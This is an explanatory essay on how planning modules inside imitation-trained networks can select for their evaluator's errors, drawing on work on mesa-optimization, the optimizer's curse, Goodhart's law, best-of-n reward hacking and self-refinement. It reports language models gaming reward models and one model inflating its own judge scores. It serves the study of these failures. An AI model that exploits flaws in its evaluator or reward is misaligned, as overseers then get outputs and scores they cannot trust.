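# Leakage of a planning module's objective into the outputs of an imitation-trained network

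## Imitators, overseers and planning modules

Imitation learning trains a neural network to reproduce the answers of a person or another system. If the person compares options before answering, training can produce a procedure inside the network that also compares options, using its own scoring rule. That rule may misjudge cases the person would judge correctly. Leakage occurs when the network gives an answer because it scores well under this rule, although the person would never have given it.

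### A road the expert would never pick

Suppose a delivery firm trains a network to copy the route choices of an experienced dispatcher. Each training example pairs a depot and a delivery address with the route the dispatcher chose. The trained network contains a route search that assembles candidate routes, estimates the driving time of each and keeps the fastest. Its estimates are good for roads with recorded speeds but poor for others. One delivery is to a farm 16 km away by the main road and 12 km away by a narrow lane with no recorded speed. The network treats the lane as an 80 km/h road and estimates 9 minutes, against 12 for the main road. Vans actually manage about 40 km/h on the lane and need 18 minutes. The network therefore recommends the lane, although the dispatcher knows it and would never send a van down it.

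The dispatcher is the overseer, the person or system whose answers the network learns to reproduce. The network is an imitator because training rewards it only for matching those answers, not for results such as an early arrival. The route search is a planning module, a part of a network that generates or refines candidates and keeps those that score well. The whole network around it, which turns the module's result into an output, is the host network. The function that estimates driving times is the evaluator, and evaluator error is the difference between its score for a candidate and the candidate's value by the overseer's standard.

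The selection criterion is whatever the module in fact selects for. Here that is short estimated driving time, which differs from short actual driving time on the lane. Leakage occurs when the selection criterion moves the host network's final output away from what the overseer would have given, so a bad estimate alone is not leakage. If other parts of the host network had learned the dispatcher's habit of avoiding farm lanes and had overridden the search, the van would have taken the main road even though the evaluator was just as wrong.

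Road data often lacks speed limits. *What is a typical signalized intersection in a city?* (2024) reports that they are scarce for Salt Lake City both in OpenStreetMap, a public map database, and in commercial services, so it uses Utah's legal defaults of 25 miles per hour for residential streets and 70 for highways. For Danish roads without a recorded limit, *UniTE* (2021) assumes 130 km/h on motorways, 80 on trunk roads, 50 on other roads in cities and 80 on everything else, which would assign 80 km/h to a farm lane. *Traffic-Aware Navigation in Road Networks* (2026) fills residential gaps with 50 km/h but notes that this is sometimes wrong, since the city of Kingston is lowering most neighbourhood limits to 40. Programmers wrote these defaults by hand, but a learned evaluator can arrive at something similar by extrapolating from the roads in its training data.

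Google Maps has a real system similar to the one in the example. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes fitting scores for a road network of some 200 million segments to 110 million recorded trips, then using an ordinary graph search to find the best-scoring path. When roads were scored only by predicted travel time, the search returned exactly the route the driver had taken in about 39 percent of cases worldwide. With the fitted scores, the figure was about 50 percent. Drivers therefore weigh other things besides time, and an evaluator that predicted travel time perfectly would still make some errors by their standard. The paper also shows a case from Nottingham where the map data wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes. The road's poor score led to a long, narrow detour until the fitted scores corrected the mistake.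 Trip records could correct the score of a road that drivers preferred, but they help much less with a lane that drivers rarely use.

### What imitation training asks for

The network assigns probability p(y | x) to answer y when the request is x. When y is the overseer's answer, the training loss is −log p(y | x). If the network assigns the dispatcher's route a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6 (with natural logarithms); at 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.9 it is 0.11. Training adjusts the network's weights step by step to reduce the average loss. When an answer is a sequence, such as a list of turns, the network predicts each turn from the ones before it, and the loss for the answer is the sum of the losses on the turns.

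The loss has no term for minutes, fuel or whether the parcel arrives, so training does not directly reward good planning. If the dispatcher always takes a slow road past a favourite café, the network must predict the slow road too to achieve a low loss. Two networks that give the same probabilities have the same loss, even if one runs a search and the other has memorized the answers. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of travel models, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) make a related distinction between imitation learning, which reproduces a policy (a rule for choosing actions in each situation), and inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer the reward behind the behavior and generally finds that more than one reward fits. Matching the dispatcher's routes therefore does not guarantee that the evaluator has captured the dispatcher's reasons.

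One reason a planning module might form is that planning requires storing less information than memorizing every turn. The Google team points out that a table of turns for every pair of current position and destination grows with the square of the number of road segments, while a table of costs grows only in proportion to that number. With 200 million segments, there are about 40 quadrillion such pairs. A network of limited size cannot store that many turns, but it might store the costs and work out each route when asked.

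*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes the general version of this argument. Listing every turn through a long maze takes many words, but a program that solves any maze is fairly short. A training process biased toward short descriptions may therefore find the general solver even if it only ever sees one maze. The paper adds that people often plan, and that a network may need something like human planning to predict what they do.

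"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses a toy model to show how varied tasks favor networks that search. Let P be the total effort available for training, N the number of task instances that each need a different policy, x the amount of search the network does on each instance, and f(x) the training effort needed to produce a network capable of that much search. Effort is measured by how many times it can halve the space of possible policies. Each instance then benefits from (P − f(x))/N + x. As N grows, the training effort per instance approaches zero, and the search term dominates. But search takes time whenever the network runs, so pressure for speed favors rules worked out in advance. Theory does not settle which effect is stronger in a given network. Researchers have found planners inside networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, but those networks were trained by reinforcement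 learning, not imitation.

### Amplification and distillation

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that there is no reason to expect a network trained purely by imitation to generalize beyond the ability of the people it copies. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed a way around this limit in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. In the amplification step, a person breaks a hard question into subquestions, passes them to copies of the current imitator and combines the answers. The person and the copies together form a stronger overseer than the person alone. Distillation then trains an imitator to give the combined answer directly, and this improved imitator supplies the copies for the next round. For example, a dispatcher with ten vans could have a copy schedule each one, and the next network would learn to produce the whole schedule at once. Christiano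 and colleagues expect the learned procedure to differ in general from the one that generated the training data, so the network might use an internal search even where the overseer did not.

### Having a goal and calling a search

The route network calls a search as a tool, roughly as a driver consults a satnav, and the rest of the network has learned to match a dispatcher. Leakage concerns networks of this kind. Other networks might pursue a goal as a whole, so that all their outputs serve one objective and any search inside them looks for ways to reach it. Still others contain no search and answer from stored rules.

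Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within it. The definition depends on the algorithm a system runs, not on its effects. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because its designer did the searching. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that meets the definition, and its mesa-objective is the criterion it uses in its search. Hubinger and colleagues warn that "mesa-optimizer" refers to the network itself, not to a subagent inside it. The planning module in the route network clearly meets their definition of an optimizer. It is less clear whether the host network does. The host network runs a search, but its output also depends on everything else it has learned about the dispatcher, and it is uncertain how much the search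 determines that output.

Abram Demski, in *Selection vs Control* (2019), objects that this definition covers only half of what people mean by optimization. In selection, a process scores many candidates and outputs only the best. In control, a system such as a thermostat or a heat-seeking missile steers along the single path it travels, and it may do so without comparing alternatives. A chess program does both, because it gets one attempt at each game but searches through many options before each move. So does the delivery firm, whose van drives one route after the module has compared dozens. Demski remarks that such an internal search can do only as well as its model allows.

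*Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021) uses a pile of rocks to explain why searching a model requires more trust than searching the world directly. Someone who compares the rocks directly on a balance has to trust only the balance. Someone who weighs each rock, enters the weights in a spreadsheet and searches the spreadsheet has to trust the calibration, the precision and the data entry, and must then find the right rock in the pile. A planning module is like the second person because it always searches a model.

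The line between networks that search and networks that don't is blurry. In the later *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski describes a continuum from brute-force search through heuristic search, methods such as binary search, direct calculation and decision trees to lookup tables. For leakage, the useful question is whether the network compares candidates by a score. A lookup table may contain a bad route to the farm, but it has no mechanism that favors bad routes. A search for the lowest estimated time favors bad routes whose times are underestimated, and the risk of choosing one grows with the number of candidates.

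### Subsystem alignment

The worry that a useful part of a system can work against the whole goes back to Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant (2018), in *Subsystem Alignment*. The essay belongs to a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) about agents that are part of the world they act on, and Demski and Garrabrant (2019) repeat the argument at article length in *Embedded Agency*. They begin with what they call a straw design, an agent with an epistemic part, whose goal is accurate beliefs, and an instrumental part, which uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the instrumental part becomes much more capable than the epistemic one, it may do best by fooling it. Demski and Garrabrant admit that treating the parts as separate agents is not very realistic, but the requirement they draw from the example doesn't rely on that assumption. They call it robustness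 to relative scale, meaning that a design should not depend on its parts being about equally powerful, and a strong search with a weak evaluator fails it.

Building parts with goals of their own is often the only efficient way to solve a problem. An agent that builds houses may need a subsystem for stairs, but one that optimizes only for stairs will produce good stairs and a bad house. The subsystem should take the rest of the house into account, but if it had the full goal of building houses, the agent would contain a second house builder. It therefore needs a narrower goal, and the difficulty is getting it to "do X" as opposed to "convince the wider system that I'm doing X". In the route network, this gap can arise without deceit. The host network can use a fast route, but the module delivers a route that looks fast to the evaluator.

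Demski and Garrabrant think the problem may be manageable where people design every subsystem. They worry more about subsystems found by searching a rich space of possible programs, as in machine learning, because nobody has written down what those subsystems are for. They also connect the problem to amplification, where a person with many copies to call on could easily set off a brute-force search that runs into Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once someone optimizes for the measure.

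Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied under the 2018 essay that the argument seems to assume parts with long-term goals. A part can instead pursue its subgoal for a limited time, within a restricted set of actions or using only "normal" strategies. When Shah writes a post, for example, he tries to make it good and thinks little about his larger goals, but he does not recheck every word or shorten every sentence as much as possible. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, added that a narrow output makes a part safer still. One of the machine-learning models he builds at work can only choose which items to show a user, and he argued that not much could go wrong even if something superhuman replaced it. David Manheim replied that the difficulty does not depend on how clever the part is, because a part that cannot receive the full objective will have an incomplete one either way. Garrabrant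 himself called the scenario of a scheming epistemic part "pretty unrealistic" and expected systems to go wrong in more random directions.

Shah's reply is a strong one for the route network. A module that can only combine existing roads can do nothing worse than pick a bad road, and one that keeps to roads the dispatcher has used before would never have proposed the lane. But a limit on time or actions only caps the damage. It doesn't improve the estimates, and even a short search can find the lane, which is a legal road. A programmer can also write limits into a module designed by hand, whereas a module produced by training has only the limits that training happened to give it.

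### Where evidence can come from

Few experiments directly test an imitator with a leaking planning module, so most of the evidence comes from related cases, and it matters whether the search runs inside or outside the network. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on inference gives examples of search outside the network, including best-of-N (draw several answers and keep the one that scores highest), beam search and Monte Carlo tree search. The lecture stresses that such a search leaves the model's behavior unchanged and only looks for the best answer. An experimenter can count the candidates exactly and swap one evaluator for another, which makes external search the cleanest setting for measuring how selection affects errors. However, this setting lacks a host network that has learned to match an overseer and might override the search's choice.

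Programmers can also build the search into the system and train the evaluator, as the Google team did. Jain and colleagues (2025) took this approach in robotics. In *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, they combined imitation with a learned model of the world and a learned reward model, so that the robot can search for ways to recover from its mistakes. On a dozen manipulation tasks, the system beat plain imitation trained on the same demonstrations, and plain imitation did not catch up even with five to ten times as many. Jain and colleagues also found the system robust to reward hacking, which means collecting a high score without doing the task. Searching with a learned evaluator therefore does not always lead to trouble, although in this case the designers knew where the search was and what it was for.

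The case closest to the route network is one where training produces a search that nobody intended. An investigator first has to show that the search exists, since a correct answer could just as well come from memory or a good rule of thumb. *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* studies this problem in small language-model-style networks trained to find shortest paths through mazes, a task chosen because the mazes and their solutions are well understood.

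## How a search selects for its evaluator's errors

A search that keeps the highest-scoring candidate favors candidates whose scores are too high. This follows from comparing imperfect scores, so it applies whether training produced the planning module or a programmer wrote it. Two small mathematical examples show when the effect is mild and when it ruins the result. Most measurements of the effect come from searches outside the network.

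### The highest of many noisy scores

Let U be a candidate's worth by the overseer's standard and V the evaluator's score. Suppose U is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The score is V = U + E, where the evaluator's error E is independent of U and normal with mean 0 and variance s², so the evaluator is noisy but not biased toward any candidate. The module draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest V.

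Each score is the sum of two independent normal variables, so scores are normal with variance 1 + s². The expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, m(n), is about 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100, so the winning score averages m(n)·√(1 + s²). Worth accounts for 1/(1 + s²) of the variance in scores, and because the variables are normal, a candidate with score v has expected worth v/(1 + s²). The winner's expected worth is therefore m(n)/√(1 + s²).

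With s = 1 and n = 100, the winner scores about 3.55 on average but is worth only 1.77. Half of its score is error, even though the error averages zero across all candidates. The search still helps, since a random candidate is worth 0 on average, and the winner's worth rises with n. A perfect evaluator would have found a candidate worth 2.51, so the noise reduces the possible gain by about 30 percent.

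Decision analysts call this gap between score and worth the optimizer's curse, a name from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Smith and Winkler considered a manager who estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the manager should expect the chosen project to be worth less than its estimate. With three projects of equal true value, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and with ten projects by 1.54.

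*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the result doesn't depend on normal distributions. Call the chosen option c and the best option b. The score of c is at least that of b because the search chose c, and the worth of c is at most that of b because b is the best. The error on c, its score minus its worth, is therefore at least as large as the error on b. Since which option is best doesn't depend on the estimates, the error on b averages zero, so the error on c must average zero or more.

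The curse weakens when the options differ clearly in value. If the true values of three projects lie one standard deviation apart, the manager picks the best one 73 percent of the time and overestimates the chosen project by 0.54 on average. The original article gave the average overestimate as 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*.

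Errors that all candidates share also do less damage, because they don't change which candidate ranks highest. Suppose two projects have equal value and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 percent of the time, and the manager picks it. If the errors always match, both estimates are too high only half the time, and the chosen estimate is right on average. A route search that underestimates every driving time by 10 percent still picks the right route.

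If s is known, Bayes' rule can remove the disappointment. For s = 1, this means halving every score. The ranking stays the same, so the module picks the same candidate but estimates its value more realistically. The choice changes only if some scores are less reliable than others and the selection rule discounts those scores more.

### One bad candidate in a thousand

Suppose the evaluator scores 999 of every 1,000 candidates exactly right. The remaining candidate has a flaw that the evaluator misreads, so it gets a score of 10 when its true value is −3. The farm lane's score is this kind of error, since the route network scores most roads accurately and a few very inaccurately.

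A sample of n candidates contains no flawed one with probability 0.999ⁿ, and the winner is then worth about m(n). Otherwise, a flawed candidate almost certainly wins, because a sound one scores above 10 only about once in 10²³ draws. The winner's expected worth is therefore about 0.999ⁿ·m(n) − 3(1 − 0.999ⁿ). The table compares this evaluator with the noisy one (s = 1).

| Candidates | Winner's score, noisy evaluator | Winner's worth, noisy evaluator | Winner's worth, rare flaw |
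|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −0.71 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | −3.00 |

When the evaluator has the rare flaw, expected worth peaks at about 2.0 with roughly 70 candidates. Beyond about 700 candidates, picking one at random would be better than using the search. The flawed evaluator would still do better than the noisy one on an ordinary accuracy test. Its scores correlate with worth at 0.92, compared with 0.71 for the noisy evaluator, and its mean squared error is 0.17, compared with 1. It also gives better results with 100 candidates, so an experimenter who tested searches only up to that size would choose it, although it fails with 1,000.

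In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) prove a general version of this result. They study systems that draw N answers from a language model, discard those that a learned safety filter rejects, and return the one that a reward model scores highest. A reward model is a network that learns to score answers, usually from human judgments. In their simplest case, a fraction ε of all draws are unsafe answers that pass the filter and score above every safe answer. The system then returns an unsafe answer with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ. If ε is 1 percent, that probability is about 63 percent with 100 draws and 99 percent with 500. The typical error of both learned models shrinks in proportion to √ε, so both can be arbitrarily accurate on average, but a number of draws proportional to 1/ε still makes failure likely. The proofs require independent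 draws, so they do not cover searches that build an answer step by step.

### Why the tail of the errors decides

A candidate can score highly because its worth is high or because the evaluator greatly overestimates it. The more common cause among the highest scores depends on the tail of the error distribution, which describes how quickly errors become rare as they get larger.

In the noisy example with s = 1, the joint probability density of worth u and error e is proportional to exp(−(u² + e²)/2). A score of 10 could come from a worth of 5 and an error of 5, which gives exp(−25), or from a worth of 0 and an error of 10, which gives exp(−50). The even split is far more likely, so a higher score still indicates higher worth. If errors larger than t instead occur with frequency 1/t³, an error above 10 occurs once in a thousand candidates, while a worth above 5 occurs about three times in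 ten million. Almost every candidate that scores 10 then has ordinary worth and a huge error.

A distribution of the second kind is heavy-tailed, meaning its tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two theorems about the expected worth of candidates with V ≥ t, where a higher threshold t represents a stronger search and errors are assumed to be independent of worth. If errors are heavy-tailed in a slightly stricter sense and worth has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected worth falls back to the average of all candidates as t grows, which is no better than choosing at random. If the chance of an error above t + 1 becomes negligible compared with the chance of one above t as t grows, and worth has no upper limit, the expected worth grows without bound. Normal errors meet this condition, which is why worth keeps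 rising in the noisy example.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the measure further doesn't help the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which form occurs.

Under Kwa and colleagues' theorem for heavy tails, the search effort is wasted. The rare flaw leads to a worse result because its errors depend on worth, and the candidates that the evaluator overrates are also bad. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that error and worth are independent. If both are normal, with variance a for worth, variance b for error and covariance c, the expected worth of candidates scoring above a high threshold m is close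 to m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this is half the score, as in the noisy example. As m rises, the correlation between score and worth among these top candidates shrinks toward zero, although their average worth keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign.

Their result for normal variables assumes that worth varies more than error. If errors vary more than worth and are largest on bad candidates, a + c in the formula can be negative. When it is negative, a stricter threshold selects worse candidates, even without heavy tails.

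Majka and El-Mhamdi also work through a heavy-tailed case where large errors are associated with low worth. As the threshold rises, expected worth falls to its minimum of zero. It falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail, because very large errors are then rarer and so occur almost only on candidates of very low worth. Predicting the result of a search therefore requires knowing which candidates have the large errors as well as how common those errors are.

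Real scores are always finite, so what matters for an actual evaluator is how its errors behave over the range the search can reach. Kwa and colleagues examined the distributions of two reward models' scores on 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a language model. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, although one test on random text was ambiguous. This is some evidence that those models have light-tailed errors. But 16,000 samples would probably miss a flaw that occurs once in a million answers, which a search over ten million would almost certainly find.

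### Four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law

Demski and Garrabrant describe four mechanisms, using a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant (2018). The noisy evaluator is an example of regressional Goodhart, where the measure is imperfectly correlated with the goal, as when a basketball coach picks players by height alone. In extremal Goodhart, optimization moves into a range where the correlation no longer holds. Demski and Garrabrant consider this harder to anticipate because behavior can change suddenly as a system scales up. The farm lane fits this description, since the network's rule for estimating speeds worked on the roads in its training data and failed on an unusual one.

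Causal Goodhart occurs when a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be longer, a reward model may learn to reward length, and selecting by its scores then produces longer answers that are no better. In a route network, the evaluator might learn to rate roads with gas stations as fast, because main roads tend to have them, and then favor a slow road with several.

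In adversarial Goodhart, the system being selected actively manipulates the measure. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their experiments were too weak to do this and warned that the trends they measured might break down once models could. Leakage does not require manipulation, as the route network shows.

### The rise and fall of true quality in best-of-n

Gao and colleagues had already found the same pattern as in the rare-flaw example when they studied language models. When they used an imperfect reward model to pick the best of n answers, true quality rose at first and then fell once n was large enough. According to the main theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025), expected true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. It can therefore rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall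 and then rise, or fall from the start.

Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded true reward, but it doesn't hold for all of them. Suppose an answer's true reward is 1 if its score lies between the 80th and 90th percentiles or in the top ten-thousandth, and 0 otherwise. The expected true reward is then 0.10 for a single draw, 0.26 for the best of 5, 0.01 for the best of 100 and almost 1 for the best of 100,000. It rises, falls and rises again, which the theorem rules out. The theorem holds if true reward changes direction at most once as the score increases. An evaluator that is reliable up to some score and misleading above it meets this condition, but one with several separate flaws may not.

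Khalaf and colleagues first tested the pattern on an evaluator they built with a known fault. They generated 60,000 answers to one summarization prompt and made the score correct except at the top of the range, where true reward fell as the score rose. Best-of-n selection improved true reward and then lowered it as n increased.

They then tested small reward models trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with 25 percent label noise. Each model scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, and a larger reward model supplied the "true" reward. With some of the small models, the true reward rose and then fell as selection increased. With others, it fell from the start, so any selection did harm. The experiment shows that ordinary trained evaluators can fail in both ways, although the larger reward model was also trained and may have errors too.

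In best-of-n, an evaluator error matters only if it changes the winner, and many errors don't. Underrating a poor candidate, for example, has no effect. Underrating the best candidate makes the result worse by the gap between it and the next choice, which is often small. Overrating is more dangerous because it can make a candidate of any quality win.

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) sort reward errors in a similar way for policy-gradient training, a form of reinforcement learning that makes well-rewarded outputs more probable. They analyze a simplified setting with a single prompt and exact gradients. In this setting, an incorrect reward is generally harmless if it is below the average reward at the start of training, unless it belongs to the best output. Errors on outputs that the model almost never produces also have a negligible effect. In a wide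 search, however, errors on improbable outputs can matter. The flawed candidate in the second example is also improbable, but it nearly always wins when the search draws 10,000 candidates.

Shang and colleagues also find that some errors help. Training can stall for a long time around a common, mediocre output, and an undeservedly low reward for that output lets training move on to better ones. Similarly, an error could help a search that proceeds in small steps by lowering the score of a mediocre candidate where the search would otherwise have stopped.

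### Local and global search

Best-of-n draws its candidates independently and compares them all. An exhaustive search compares every possible candidate. Both are global searches, meaning they can go directly to a candidate unlike any they have already evaluated. A local search starts from one candidate, tries small changes and keeps those that raise the score. If the candidate is a list of numbers, the search can also compute the slope of the score and move in the direction where it rises fastest.

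Since V = U + E, the slope of the score is the slope of worth plus the slope of the error, and each step follows both. Suppose a candidate consists of 10,000 numbers and the error rises by 0.01 for each unit increase in any of them. If each number changes by 0.1 up or down at random, the effects mostly cancel out, and the error typically shifts by about 0.1. If every change follows the slope, the error rises by 10. Adversarial examples work the same way, combining many small changes to an input, such as an image, so that a network misclassifies it. A local search can therefore reach errors that random sampling would almost never produce, in regions absent from the evaluator's training data.

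Kwa and colleagues ran a search of this kind against Starling 7B-alpha, a reward model, using a faster version of a method for finding text that makes chatbots comply with requests they would normally refuse. After 1,000 iterations, the best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the baseline language model. The baseline model had about a 1 in 10⁵⁸² chance of producing that sequence, so the search had gone far outside normal text without finding an enormous score. Kwa and colleagues calculate that selecting high-scoring answers from the baseline model's usual output would have raised the score much more for the same overall departure from its normal behavior.

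A local search stops when no small change improves the score, which may happen before it reaches the worst error. If the flawed candidates in the second example are isolated, their neighbors' scores don't lead toward them, so a local search finds one only by chance. An exhaustive search always finds them.

Suppose the route network's module starts from the main road and replaces one stretch at a time. It will find the farm lane, which takes only one replacement. It will miss any route that needs two replacements if each alone looks slower, whether the route is good or bad.

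Local search is safer than global search if it starts from something the overseer would do, takes few steps, and the evaluator's errors are isolated. Restarting it from many points removes much of this advantage, because some of those points may lie close to an isolated error. Local search is more dangerous than global search if errors rise steadily in some direction away from familiar candidates, unless the evaluator was trained on candidates from its own search. The risk of global search also depends on where its candidates come from. The best of 100 answers from a good imitator can only be an answer that the imitator gives fairly often, whereas a search that follows the slope of the evaluator's score can reach answers the imitator would almost never give.

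### The empty translation

Machine translation is an example of searching an imitator's own probabilities. A translation network trains on sentences paired with human translations, so the translators are its overseers. The network assigns a probability to every possible translation, and developers usually search for a translation with a high one. This search runs outside the network but uses the network as its evaluator.

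Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, developed a way to find the translation to which a network assigns the highest probability. A network's probability for a sentence is the product of its probabilities for each word, so adding a word always lowers it. Their program could therefore abandon a partial translation as soon as its probability fell below that of the most probable complete one found so far. They tested it on 2,169 English sentences, using a network that translated into German.

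The most probable translation was the empty string for 51.8 percent of the sentences. Greedy search, which picks the most probable word at each step, never returned an empty translation, and neither did beam search with a width of 10, which keeps the ten best partial translations at each step. Beam search missed the most probable translation for 57.7 percent of sentences but scored 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Exact search always found the most probable translation but scored 2.1. With a larger and better network, the empty string was still the most probable translation for 25.8 percent of sentences.

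Quality already falls at beam widths that developers could use in practice. In Felix Stahlberg's survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), BLEU peaks at a beam width of 10, and wider beams give translations that are too short. The evaluator's main error concerned length. When Stahlberg and Byrne restricted exact search to translations of the correct length, on about half of the test sentences, it scored 37.9, compared with 37.0 for beam search. Exhaustive search therefore worked with the same evaluator once it could no longer reach the outputs that the evaluator scored wrongly.

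A translation network can favor an empty output, even though no translator gives one. Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, traced this preference to two features of training, after removing all empty sentences from their English-German data. One is label smoothing, a common technique that trains the network to be slightly less than certain of each correct word. These small reductions in probability compound over a sentence. In their example, a 20-word translation has a log probability of about −8.0 without smoothing, compared with −8.9 for the empty string. With smoothing, the translation falls to −10.2 and the empty string to −9.4, which makes the empty string more probable.

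The other feature is the marker that ends every sentence, which is the same for sentences of all lengths. Learning to stop after 15 or 25 words therefore also makes the network somewhat more likely to stop immediately. When Shi and colleagues gave each length its own marker, the share of empty outputs in a very wide beam search for German-to-English translation fell from 52.5 percent to 2.5 percent.

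*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) gives a later explanation that applies even if the network has no faults. An open-ended request has many good answers, so the probability is divided among them, while a bad answer such as the empty string is always the same. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts and the training data occasionally contains one of ten bad outputs instead. If this happens more often than about 8 times in 10³⁰, a bad output is more probable than any single good abstract. A network that learned these frequencies perfectly would still rank the bad output first, although anyone sampling from the network would almost never see it. For a sentence with only 20 good translations, the bad outputs would have to make up more than a third of the data for this to happen.

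The two explanations probably apply to different cases. Rare bad examples cannot account for Shi and colleagues' English-German results, because the training data contained no empty translations. Such examples are a more plausible cause in models trained on large collections of web text. Yoshida and colleagues found that for LLaMA-7B, a general language model, the empty string was the most probable response to 70.7 percent of 1,000 prompts. For two versions trained further on full responses, the figures were 16 and 7.7 percent. The prompts with non-empty top responses were mostly factual questions with a single answer, as the argument predicts.

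If Yoshida and colleagues are right, even an imitator with no excess loss can give bad answers when a search picks its most probable output. The imitator's probabilities would be correct, but the answers would be bad by the overseer's standard because the single most common answer need not be the best one.

### Searching against a model's own judgment

An evaluator can also be a language model that grades answers in words and numbers. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 revise 23 college application essays. In each run, the same model was both author and judge. The judge scored the essay and suggested changes, and the author rewrote it. Repeating this cycle five times is a short local search. Human readers graded every version by the same written criteria, without knowing its history.

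With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human ones, and human scores fell in the final round. Both kept improving only for grammar and punctuation. A separate copy of the judge, given each essay without the earlier conversation, stayed close to the human scores, so the error had developed during the search. When the author and judge were given different amounts of the conversation, the gap between judge and humans was no longer statistically significant. GPT-4 also inflated its scores, but the human ratings of its later essays rose too. Both models are now old, so little can be inferred about current ones from the size of the effect. The experiment does show that an evaluator's errors can grow during a search if the evaluator shares information with the process that generates the candidates.

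*More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) compares two evaluators in the same search. One is a language model's own confidence in the text so far, and the other is a separate network trained to judge whether a step of mathematical reasoning is correct. Three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 5,975 reasoning questions, using beam search over whole reasoning steps rather than single words.

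Dalal and colleagues predict a limit on useful search strength. Suppose one candidate is correct and the other n − 1 are worse by Δ, and that all scores have independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. The best score among the wrong candidates exceeds their true value by about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)). This excess equals Δ when n = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²). That is about 8 candidates for Δ = 2σ and 91 for Δ = 3σ, so a modest improvement in the evaluator permits a much wider search.

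The formula gives the point where a wrong candidate is likely to win, but selection can still help beyond that point. If the scores have independent noise from the same distribution, the correct candidate is more likely to win than any other, so choosing the top-scoring candidate is more accurate than choosing at random from the same pool. Accuracy falls below that of a model that makes no selection only if the evaluator's errors favor wrong steps, for example because those steps read fluently.

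The results with the models' own confidence as the evaluator suggest that the search selected for the evaluator's errors. Going from one candidate per step to sixteen left one model's accuracy unchanged and lowered that of the other two by 5.4 and 3.9 percentage points, although the results for the model with the larger drop also varied more between runs. With the separate evaluator, the same change raised accuracy in all three models by 3.4 to 8.9 points.

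## What imitation training does to the evaluator

When an imitator contains a planning module, training corrects the module's evaluator only through the answers the search produces. The evaluator can misjudge a candidate without raising the loss, as long as the search still ends at the overseer's answer. Most of the evidence comes from networks whose designers built the search into the architecture, which lets an experimenter read the evaluator's scores directly and change the search after training.

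### Sending the error back through the search

The evaluator in these networks usually computes an energy, a number that is low for good candidates and high for bad ones. Let E(x, y) be the energy of candidate y for request x. The network starts from a guess and repeats the step

y := y − a · ∂E(x, y)/∂y

where a is the step size. Each step moves the candidate a little way downhill, and after a fixed number of steps the network outputs whatever y it has reached. Training compares this final y with the overseer's answer and sends the error back through all the steps into the weights of E. Every step already contains a slope, so this requires slopes of slopes, which cost more to compute than ordinary training but not prohibitively more. Belanger, Yang and McCallum (2017), in *End-to-End Learning for Structured Prediction Energy Networks*, trace the method to work by Domke in 2012 and apply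 it to tasks such as cleaning up noisy depth images.

The loss depends on E only through its slope at the points the search visits. It doesn't require the overseer's answer to have the lowest energy of all candidates, or even a lower energy than its neighbors.

Suppose the dispatcher always sends a van out at 9:00, and a network has to predict the departure time with a search that starts at 8:00 and takes two steps. If time is measured in hours after 8:00 and the energy is a parabola with its turning point at c, each step multiplies the distance from c by a constant q, which depends on the step size and the parabola's curvature. After T steps, the search is at y = c(1 − qᵀ). It reaches 9:00 after two steps whenever c = 1/(1 − q²), and many different evaluators satisfy that equation.

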